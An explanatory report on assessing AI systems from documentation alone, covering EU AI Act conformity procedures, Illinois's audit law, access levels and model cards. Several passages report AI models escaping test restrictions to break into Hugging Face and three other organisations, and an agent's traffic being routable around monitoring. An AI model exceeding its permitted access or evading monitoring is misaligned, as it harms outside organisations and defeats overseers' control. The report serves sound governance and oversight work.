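# Assessing AI systems from documentation alone, without running them

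## What a documentation-only assessment is and who carries one out

In a documentation-only assessment, a reviewer judges whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets a requirement without testing a running instance (a working copy of the system that takes inputs and gives observable outputs). The requirement may come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own safety policy. The reviewer reads the research literature and what the provider (the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market) has written about the system, and may ask the provider's staff questions.

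Many judgements about AI are made from documentation alone. Some European product-safety procedures allow this, government departments fill in questionnaires about systems they have not yet started using, and outside experts comment on companies' risk reports without access to the internal models.

The terms vary in meaning between publications. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" for a range of arrangements in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, distinguishes verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which means measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that operates it. It uses "assessment" to cover both. A reviewer working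 only from documentation can do some verification, such as checking that a reported accuracy figure agrees with the results behind it, and some evaluation, such as judging whether a safeguard suits its purpose.

### Completeness, design and behaviour

Asking whether a system meets a requirement involves three questions. The first, completeness, is whether the documents cover everything they must. The second, design, is whether a system that matched its description exactly would meet the requirement. The third, behaviour, is whether the system the provider built works as described.

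The answers can differ widely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what auditors need to see, gives an example. Around 2017, a formula in Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Complete documentation of the feed would have included that number and satisfied a reviewer checking for completeness. A reviewer assessing the design might have objected that the formula would promote emotional posts, because people react most to what stirs them up. Establishing how the feed behaved required data. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

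The same paper has a notation that makes the difference exact. Let *f* be the trained system, a function from inputs to outputs, and let *g* turn the requirement into a number, so that the system complies if and only if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. Suppose a hiring tool must select applicants from groups G₁ and G₂ at rates no more than η apart. Then

*g*(*f*) = |E[*f*(*x*) | G₁] − E[*f*(*x*) | G₂]| − η,

where *f*(*x*) is 1 if the tool selects applicant *x* and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over the applicants in question. The formula needs *f* itself. A reviewer with only documents has a description of *f*, and perhaps somebody else's measurement of the two averages. That may be enough to work out whether the described tool would comply, but the reviewer has to take on trust that the description fits the tool.

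Auditors of companies' IT controls already keep these questions apart. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* explains that in a type 1 SOC 2 audit, the auditor considers whether a service company has described its system fairly and whether its controls are suitably designed. A type 2 audit also considers whether the controls operate effectively. A documentation-only assessment of an AI system is closer to type 1, but it starts from a description that only has to be complete, whereas a fair description has to be accurate.

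### The documents and the people who write them

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed schemes for documenting AI and 21 empirical studies of such schemes. It sorts documents by subject (data, models, whole systems, or methods and processes) and people into producers and consumers of documents. A reviewer is a consumer, but often not the one the document was written for. The technical reports on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which can exceed fifty pages, suit AI researchers. A document that satisfies a compliance team may be little help to the people who deploy the system.

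Technical documentation in the legal sense is an exception, because the provider writes it for a reviewer. The European Commission's *Differences between Conformity Assessment Modules* (2008) lists the usual contents for products in general: a description of the product, design drawings with explanations, the standards the manufacturer applied, design calculations and test reports. The manufacturer writes this documentation to show that the product complies.

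Developers publish model cards and system cards, usually with a release, for users and the wider public. A model card describes one model's intended uses, training, evaluation and known limits. A system card may also cover the product around the model, including its filters, third-party software and user interface. This wider scope matters because a component may behave differently once it is part of a larger system, as Winecoff and Bogen point out.

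Of the documents a reviewer might read, test reports give the most direct evidence of how a system behaves. They record runs made by the provider's engineers, a laboratory the provider hired or an independent group, usually to support a decision about release or compliance. An assessment that relies on them is still documentation-only, because the reviewer did not choose the inputs or watch the outputs. The reviewer also has to find out which version of the system the testers ran, and on what data.

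A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Developers write these reports for regulators, the public and their own management, and may keep a fuller version in-house. Researchers write papers to persuade other researchers that a method works or a finding holds. The system described in a paper may differ from the one in use.

Some documentation shows things that no test could. Winecoff and Bogen note that nobody can deduce from a finished system how people labelled its data or what ethical and legal reviews took place, and that such facts are hard to reconstruct later. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives a legal reason why this matters, which is that much of US law considers intent when assigning blame, and a trained model gives no insight into its developers' reasoning.

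Winecoff and Bogen also warn that complete documentation is different from transparency. A company may keep thorough records and release none of them. A reviewer who finds a gap therefore cannot tell whether the company skipped the work or did not share the records.

### Reading code

Reading source code counts as documentation-only assessment as long as the reviewer doesn't run it. Code shows more than prose does because it contains the instructions the machine follows, while a design document only describes them, provided the code is the version in use.

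How much an assessor can learn without running a system depends on the kind of software. A conventional program's rules are in its code, and a patient reader can follow them line by line. In a system that learns from data, most of the behaviour depends on the weights, the numerical values set during training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses the term "model skeleton" for the architecture and the connections between components without the weights. A skeleton shows a system's inputs, its outputs and the number of components in between. When the social media platform X released the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders could see that half of a user's content came from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere. A skeleton can also expose a mismatch between a company's claims and its system, but it seldom proves compliance, because two models with the same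 skeleton can behave very differently.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, worked through the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and found that its questions concern documentation exclusively. The catalogue is therefore nearly impossible to use on a project that consists of code alone. They see this as an advantage where the technology is proprietary, since documentation might then suffice. It might suffice for the catalogue, but a reviewer who can get the code should read it to answer the design question.

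### Who reviews without running, and why

*Why it Remains Challenging to Assess Artificial Intelligence* (Brecker, Lins and Sunyaev, 2023) describes three parties to an assessment: the provider, the assessor, and the users who want reassurance. Assessors review system documentation and protection measures, interview employees and visit sites. Whether they also run the system depends on who they are and what obstacles they face.

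Notified bodies are independent organisations, designated under European Union law, that carry out conformity assessments, the procedures for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. The law sometimes lets them examine a design on paper because, according to the European Commission, examining a full specimen may be uneconomic or unnecessary. Cost can also limit outside scrutiny of large AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that the most basic of the audits it proposes would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Cost is a much weaker reason to rely on documentation alone when a model is small and anyone can download it.

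Buyers typically rely on assessments by the seller and third parties, and many lack the expertise to do more. Regulators often receive only a written assessment. California's privacy law requires certain businesses to submit regular risk assessments but explicitly does not require them to divulge trade secrets. Brecker and colleagues cite the best-known conflict over secrecy, which concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its owner treats the calculations as trade secrets and does not disclose them for public audit.

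Secrecy is a weaker reason for preferring documents to tests than it seems. Someone who can only send inputs and observe outputs learns little about how a system works. But a full description of the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A provider that offers documents but refuses queries on grounds of secrecy is therefore either offering very general documents or refusing for some other reason.

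Sometimes there is nothing to run yet. Canada requires federal institutions to complete an impact assessment before an automated decision system goes into production. The assessment is a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. Canada also requires testing and monitoring. Late in a system's life, its developers may have left. Autischer and colleagues assessed an emotion recognition system in that state, though *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) later described a rebuilt version that its makers could test.

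The remaining reviewers are those to whom the provider has not given access. Academic researchers sometimes examine a system without telling its owner. Outside reviewers of risk reports, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, may have to assess claims about models that the developer uses only internally, so they cannot test a public product instead.

### Levels of access

A reviewer's access depends on what the provider allows. The levels below are ordered from least access to most, and documentation-only assessment covers those at which the reviewer cannot query the system.

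| Access level | What the reviewer has | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | System cards, published risk reports, research papers, open code | A check of completeness, consistency and the design as published |
| Non-public documents with answers to questions | Internal test results, incident logs, unredacted reports, replies from staff | The evidence behind public claims, and a chance to fill gaps |
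| Queries to the model | Inputs of the reviewer's choice and the resulting outputs ("black-box" access) | Direct observation of behaviour |
| Access to the model's internals | Weights and internal activity, often with the ability to retrain ("white-box" access) | A stronger search for failures, and evidence about their causes |
| Employee-like access | Internal systems, staff and records, usually on site | How the company uses and oversees the model in practice |

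The ladder is a simplification. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) treats documents, code, training data and internal findings as a separate dimension, "outside-the-box" access, which an auditor can have in any amount, whatever their access to the model. A reviewer who has extensive internal documents but cannot query the model may know more about some matters than one who can only query it.

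Several authors would not call a documentation-only assessment an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit almost always requires the ability to query the system, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, sets the same minimum. Even the lowest of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes queries to several versions of the model. Auditors at that level still take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect gaps between documentation and actual practice. A reviewer who cannot query the model has even less evidence for checking those statements.

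These arguments are strong when the dispute is about a system's behaviour. They are much weaker against a finding that a file is incomplete or a design inadequate, which a reader can reach without querying the system. Diakopoulos also holds that access must match the scope of the audit. An inquiry into governance, into who knew what and when, relies more on case studies and journalistic methods than on inputs and outputs.

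### What documents add to other access

Documents remain useful to reviewers who can test, for reasons Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) give in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They observe that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. Much of the risk now comes from developers' own use of their models, and it depends on permissions, monitoring and escalation that such an interface does not expose. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their restrictions and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators inside the developer, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to hosting such evaluators.

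Such evaluators would gather evidence from infrastructure, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues see the main benefit of the documents as letting evaluators scrutinize the developer's own claims. If a company reports that its monitoring catches a certain share of harmful actions, the underlying assessment may show that the tests used weak attacks or missed part of the pipeline. Evaluators need internal records to find such flaws, since a published catch rate alone gives a reader little to check.

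Documents also guide the rest of the evaluation. Incident reports and logs of AI agents' actions show where safeguards failed and whether anyone noticed, so evaluators can decide which systems to attack and whom to interview. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* similarly notes that if development records show that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training data, an auditor knows which social biases to look for.

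Charnock and colleagues expect no single source of information to be enough. Staff know things that nobody has written down, and a developer that knows the date of a review can tidy its files beforehand. Some flaws appear only in the live system. During METR's pilot at Anthropic, changing one setting was enough to route an agent's traffic around the monitoring, a weakness METR called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the infrastructure. Lawyers and other staff must also find and redact documents, and a court may later compel their disclosure, which makes developers reluctant to share them.

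The practical evidence so far comes from two short engagements, three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI, so the case for combining sources rests more on argument than on measurement. A reviewer who has only the documents can still apply half of the method by using the logs and incident reports to list the tests that someone with access should run.

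## What the law accepts on paper and when it calls for tests

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to supply documents, but it requires an outside check of only some of these systems. High-risk systems include tools that screen job applicants, identify people from their faces, or act as safety components in products such as medical devices. They must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must test these systems before putting them on the market, using metrics and thresholds they chose in advance. Whether anyone else must then run the system depends on the type of system and on how a reader judges the provider's documents.

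A provider can even decide on paper whether its system is high-risk. Article 6 exempts a system used in a listed area, such as education or employment, if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider documents this judgement before sale and gives the document to a national authority on request.

### The technical file

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation for a high-risk system:

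- a general description, with the intended purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions for use
- an account of development, including any pre-trained components, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the architecture and the computing power used
- data sheets on the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data
- the testing procedures, the test data, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and the test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible
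- the system's limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes and the human oversight it needs
- cybersecurity measures, the risk management system, changes over the system's life, the standards the provider applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring after sale

The test logs are probably the most useful item for a reviewer, who can use them to check a headline accuracy figure against the runs behind it. The file does not have to contain the training data, source code or trained model.

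Small companies may supply these elements on a simplified form. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act that July, extended this option to somewhat larger firms. Notified bodies must accept the form but can still ask for more evidence.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

The Act has two conformity assessment procedures of its own. Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider carries out the whole assessment. It checks that its quality management system (its documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring) meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and verifies that the development process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. None of these steps involves running the system, so tests count only through the reports already in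 the file. Annex VI is in effect a documentation-only assessment, even though the provider could easily test the system.

The other procedure, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, brings in a notified body, which assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) works out which systems follow which route. Much depends on harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Where standards are lacking, the Commission can adopt common specifications for the same purpose.

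| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, at the provider's choice | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Systems for other listed uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement | Annex VI | The provider |
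| AI safety components in products under certain EU product laws, such as medical devices and lifts | The product law's procedure, with parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |

The biometric group covers remote identification, sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. A provider that wanted to market the facial emotion recognition system that Autischer and colleagues assessed would therefore need a notified body unless it had fully applied the standards. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place. The provider of the hiring tool in the previous section's formula could assess the tool itself and sell it without an outsider measuring its selection rates.

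Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German Accreditation Body, think that a one-time examination is inconclusive when a system keeps learning or when nobody can follow its workings. Its behaviour may change or be hard to predict, so an assessor also has to look at how the organisation handles change, and has to come back later. Annex VII provides for this through visits to the provider's premises and periodic audits, but Annex VI has no equivalent. Jacobs and colleagues argue from the legal texts and general properties of machine learning, and give no cases in which an assessment failed. Their argument is most convincing for systems that learn in use. If a provider freezes its model, a tester can examine a system that stays the same, though its accuracy may still fall as the users or the setting change.

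Most product laws predate the AI Act. Some of their procedures examine only the product, while others examine only the organisation's quality assurance. The Act originally added AI-specific checks of documentation to these procedures, but no assessment of the quality management system. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have added that assessment but not the documentation checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that in some cases nobody would then have had to assess the AI system itself. The final text of the Omnibus requires both the documentation checks and the assessment of the quality management system.

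One gap they identified is that the AI Act does not treat AI as high-risk when the product containing it needs no third-party assessment under its own law. Custom-made medical software can inform diagnoses on which a patient's life depends, and belong to the highest risk class for medical devices, without needing such an assessment. The provider then has no duty under the AI Act to write an Annex IV file, so a reviewer may have only the documents required by medical device law.

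### How a notified body gets from the file to the model

Under point 4.3 of Annex VII, the notified body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection. It can then compare the data sheets with the data. For example, if the provider of an emotion recognition system reports good accuracy for older people, the notified body can count how many older faces the test set contains.

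If the documentation leaves doubts, point 4.4 allows the notified body to require further evidence or further tests from the provider. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". "Shall" makes this testing a duty, although "as appropriate" leaves room for judgement. Because the duty arises only when the body is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, a body that finds the test reports convincing can issue a certificate without running the system itself.

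Point 4.5 sets much stricter conditions for access to the trained model. The notified body must need the access to assess conformity, must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and must give reasons for its request. It can then see the "training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

Points 4.4 and 4.5 are hard to reconcile, because nobody can test a system without some way of running it, yet point 4.5 makes access to the model a last resort. The most workable reading is that point 4.4 covers tests with ordinary inputs and outputs, perhaps on a copy that the provider hosts, and that point 4.5 covers access to the weights and other internals. A notified body would then get the data first, query the system next and see the internals last. By contrast, outside evaluators of frontier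 models can usually query the model from the start but rarely see the training data.

The order suggests that the legislators considered a good file sufficient for a certificate but wanted a way to go further when a reader had doubts. This works for faults that are visible in the file, such as a tiny test set, a missing group of people or a metric that does not suit the purpose. It works badly if the file is consistent but wrong, because the reader then has no reason to demand more.

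A notified body can more safely refuse a certificate on the basis of documents than grant one. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the notified body can establish this from the data and their documentation, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again, even if its measured accuracy is high.

The conditions for testing also loosen once a system has its certificate. The notified body must audit the quality management system periodically, and point 5.3 lets it run additional tests on certified systems during those audits, even if it has found nothing unsatisfactory. It is impossible to say how often notified bodies will run such tests, since the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

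### Dates, standards and notified bodies

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, employment and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. In general, a system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. So for years to come, reviewers will meet high-risk systems in lawful use whose providers never had to write an Annex IV file.

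Late standards were the main reason for the delay. The European standards organisations missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, didn't go out for public comment until that October. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", so that manufacturers can satisfy the AI Act and the product laws together.

A standard creates the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A reviewer should check the Journal for any standard cited in a technical file, because a draft or a general international standard on the same subject does not have this legal effect. The provider of a biometric system can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied published standards or common specifications that cover the requirements.

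Notified bodies need a designation for the type of system they assess. The Omnibus added a list of designation codes, with separate entries for emotion recognition and for systems that process images and video. Bodies that already work under the product laws may assess the AI in those products if their existing notification shows that they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. For some systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for outside assessment, though notified bodies will carry it out.

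Accreditation to audit management systems does not by itself show that a body can judge a technical system. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies recommends a standard for product certifiers (EN ISO/IEC 17065) for work under Annex VII, because the work goes beyond auditing a management system. Anyone relying on a certificate can look up the issuing body's designation in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies.

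### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not go through conformity assessment before release. Their providers must keep documentation, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which it is presumed under Article 51 to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

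A reader can estimate this number from two facts about the training run. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the values set in training) and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

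Providers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can often do this calculation before training ends. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. The model may therefore enter the class before there is a finished version to test. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds.

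Documents are good evidence here because the presumption concerns how the provider trained the model, which hardware records can confirm. But training compute is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The classification leads to more testing, since Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke failures.

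To check compliance, the Commission can again start with documentation. Article 91 allows it to request the documentation the provider must keep and any other information it needs. If that information is insufficient for assessing compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, without first finding the documentation insufficient. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. These conditions are considerably easier to meet than those in point 4.5 of Annex VII, which requires a notified body to have exhausted every other reasonable means first.

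The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, covers technical access to models, the selection of experts and the conduct of proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can itself lead to a fine.

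So far the Commission has used its power to request information. It sent its first requests to leading developers in late August, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Commission's inquiries to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and to another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

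Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests to developers of the most advanced models cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question is whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. A written reply can describe such an environment, but OpenAI's models had escaped from one the company presumably believed was secure.

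By early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings may open in December or January. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Neither documents nor tests of the models can settle this dispute, because it is about the scope of the law.

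Staffing may also determine how often the AI Office goes beyond documents. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The office is asking experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require an annual independent audit, though California and New York have similar transparency laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer that skips the audit can face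 a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", but nowhere obliges the auditor to test a model. The audit is therefore narrower than news coverage made it sound. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* said the law would enable "independent inspections of AI systems".

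The audit still covers more than the existence of a written policy. The section in question requires a developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The law firm Cooley (2026) fairly describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The move resembles the step from a type 1 to a type 2 SOC 2 audit. However, the processes may work as intended even if the model is unsafe.

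Suppose a framework commits the developer to testing each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delaying release if the score exceeds a threshold. The auditor would check that staff ran the test, applied the threshold and sent the result to the right people, but would not have to repeat the test. The statute sets no threshold of its own, so a developer with a lenient one could pass the audit.

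The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who took this prohibition seriously would want to know whether the published claims are true, and might have to look beyond the records to find out.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The statute leaves open whether these materials include a model the auditor can query. Developers may insist on review at their own premises and restrict copying and note-taking, which makes it harder to compare long documents. The audit report must describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, so readers of the published version should be able to tell whether the auditor ran the model, unless the developer has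 redacted that part.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more direct about testing. It commits the companies that sign it to having qualified independent evaluators carry out model evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues note. Illinois requires a developer's framework to describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that promises outside tests in its framework must arrange them, and the auditor can check whether it did.

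## Setting the question and taking stock of the documents

A reviewer who works from documents starts the same way under any law or policy. They define the system, restate each requirement as a claim that could be false, list the evidence that would settle each claim, collect and date the documents, and record every gap. Later checks seldom reveal mistakes made at this stage. For example, a reviewer who mixes up two versions of a model can verify every figure and still reach a conclusion about the wrong version.

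Autischer and colleagues went through this preparation in their 2025 attempt to certify an emotion recognition system. They assessed EmoPy, an open-source toolkit that infers emotions from facial expressions, as the artist Karen Palmer used it in her installation RIOT. A visitor watches a film set in a dangerous riot. At intervals, a webcam captures the visitor's face, EmoPy predicts an emotion, and the prediction determines the next part of the film.

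### Defining the system

A provider can retrain a model and keep its product name, so the reviewer should note the version number and release date as well as the name. The reviewer can also ask the provider for a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Documents need versions too. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), which offers templates for the AI Act's technical documentation, recommends keeping each version of a document as an unchangeable record of one moment, so that people can reconstruct past results. It has separate templates for data, models and applications, and each application's document refers to the documents for the models and datasets the application uses. A reviewer can follow these references to check that the model document describes the model in the product, not its predecessor.

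The boundary of the system determines which failures an assessment covers. Autischer and colleagues left out most of the installation and assessed only the part that receives centred images from the webcam and returns predictions. This made the task manageable but excluded the step that centres the face. If that step worked worse for some visitors than for others, the assessment would have missed it.

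The intended use determines how much a failure matters. A wrong prediction in RIOT spoils a scene, whereas the same error in a police interview could mislead an officer about a suspect. The reviewer should take the intended use from the provider's documents and treat any other use as a separate question.

### From requirements to claims

Legal requirements often contain words such as "appropriate". Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but no evidence can show that a system falls short until someone specifies the level and the conditions. If a provider chose a threshold of 70%, the reviewer could write a claim that a test report could show to be false: "Given webcam images taken in normal exhibition lighting, version 2.1 names the labelled emotion correctly at least 70% of the time in every age group." If the provider set no threshold, the reviewer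 should record a gap, because the Act requires providers to choose their thresholds before testing.

Checklists help reviewers avoid missing a requirement. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a toolkit for recruitment systems that use another company's language model. They broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Many of the questions ask for a description, such as how the developers chose their evaluation metrics, and almost any honest answer would satisfy them. Others are closer to claims, such as whether the test data represent the setting in which people will use the system. A reviewer can make this checkable by asking for the share of CVs in each language in the test data and among real applicants.

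Punzi and colleagues wrote the toolkit for providers, who want to show that their systems satisfy every item. A reviewer needs evidence that could count for or against the system, and should list it before opening the file, since it is easy to settle for whatever the provider included. The toolkit has good examples. For a question about which features of a candidate the provider assumes predict job performance, it suggests reports of ablation tests, in which developers remove one attribute from a CV and record how the score changes. If removing a postcode lowers the score, the provider can't claim that the system ignores where people live.

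### Four kinds of requirement

The evidence needed to support a claim depends on the kind of requirement. A requirement may be that a record exists, that staff followed a process, that the design has a certain property, or that the system behaves in a certain way. Several articles of the AI Act contain more than one kind, so the table splits them.

| Kind of requirement | Where it appears in Articles 9 to 15 | What documents can settle |
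|---|---|---|
| A record exists | Art. 9: documented risk management system<br>Art. 11: technical documentation<br>Art. 13: instructions for use<br>Art. 15: accuracy figures in those instructions | Whether the record exists and covers the required points. A reviewer with the full file needs nothing else. |
| Staff followed a process | Art. 9: identifying risks, testing before sale<br>Art. 10: collecting, labelling and examining data | Whether dated logs, minutes and reports fit the claimed process. Staff may still have recorded steps they skipped. |
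| The design has a property | Art. 10: representative data<br>Art. 12: automatic logging<br>Art. 13: outputs that users can interpret<br>Art. 14: tools for human oversight<br>Art. 15: backups and fail-safes | Whether the system as described has the property. The built system may differ. |
| The system behaves in a certain way | Art. 9: acceptable remaining risk<br>Art. 14: people can override the system in practice<br>Art. 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Whether other people's test results support the claim. A bad result can refute it. The weight of a good one depends on who ran the tests and how. |

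Some placements are debatable. Whether a recruiter can interpret a score depends on both the recruiter and the design, so a trial with real users would show more than a drawing of the interface. If the reviewer can see the data and count what is in it, the entry for representative data is easier to settle than the others in its row.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown. It groups the Act's obligations into 11 requirements, divides these into 48 smaller ones and attaches 66 verification methods. It classifies each method as a control, which concerns procedures, documentation and safeguards, or a test, which concerns behaviour or performance. It also notes whether the method applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. Its tables contain 53 controls and 13 tests.

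The labels do not show whether anyone has to run the system, so we cannot infer from these numbers that a reader could do about four fifths of the work. For example, one control is to confirm that a human operator can take over at any time during operation. A reader can establish from the design that an override exists, but only a trial shows that it works under load. Conversely, at least six of the 13 tests consist of checking whether somebody has done some testing or compiled the results. In one, the assessor examines whether the provider conducts red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A dated report is enough to establish this, regardless of what the attackers found.

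A reviewer can use the mapping as a list of methods, then work out the kind of requirement by asking what observation would show the claim to be false. For example, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. To check this, the reviewer needs outputs paired with the correct answers, either from the provider's test logs or from a new run.

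Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to a system at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries in the results describe finished work, such as an evaluation of early models under heavy simulated traffic. Others are instructions, such as ensuring that the system has a fallback mode, or plans, such as adding a notice "in future deployments" that AI is active. That is reasonable for an ongoing project, but a reviewer who copied the table would credit Scania with safeguards it may not have built yet. Each claim needs a note on whether the provider has done the work or only intends to.

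### Collecting and dating the documents

A model card is a natural starting point, but other documents often contain information it lacks. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined what the makers of 26 code generation models disclose about ethical sourcing. Technical papers had the strongest disclosure on ten of the 20 aspects, and model and dataset cards on only four, although documentation standards for cards address 14 of the 20. None of the 26 model cards had a completed carbon emissions field, even though some technical papers had evidence on emissions.

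Model cards tend to be weakest on the topics a safety reviewer most needs them to cover. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Over 90% covered the architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, or how people can understand a model's workings. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections frequently rely on disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no evaluation protocol or observed failures. Such a warning may satisfy a requirement to warn users, but it provides almost no evidence of how the model behaves. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in the depth of documentation, so a model's popularity is also a poor indicator of how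 thoroughly it is documented.

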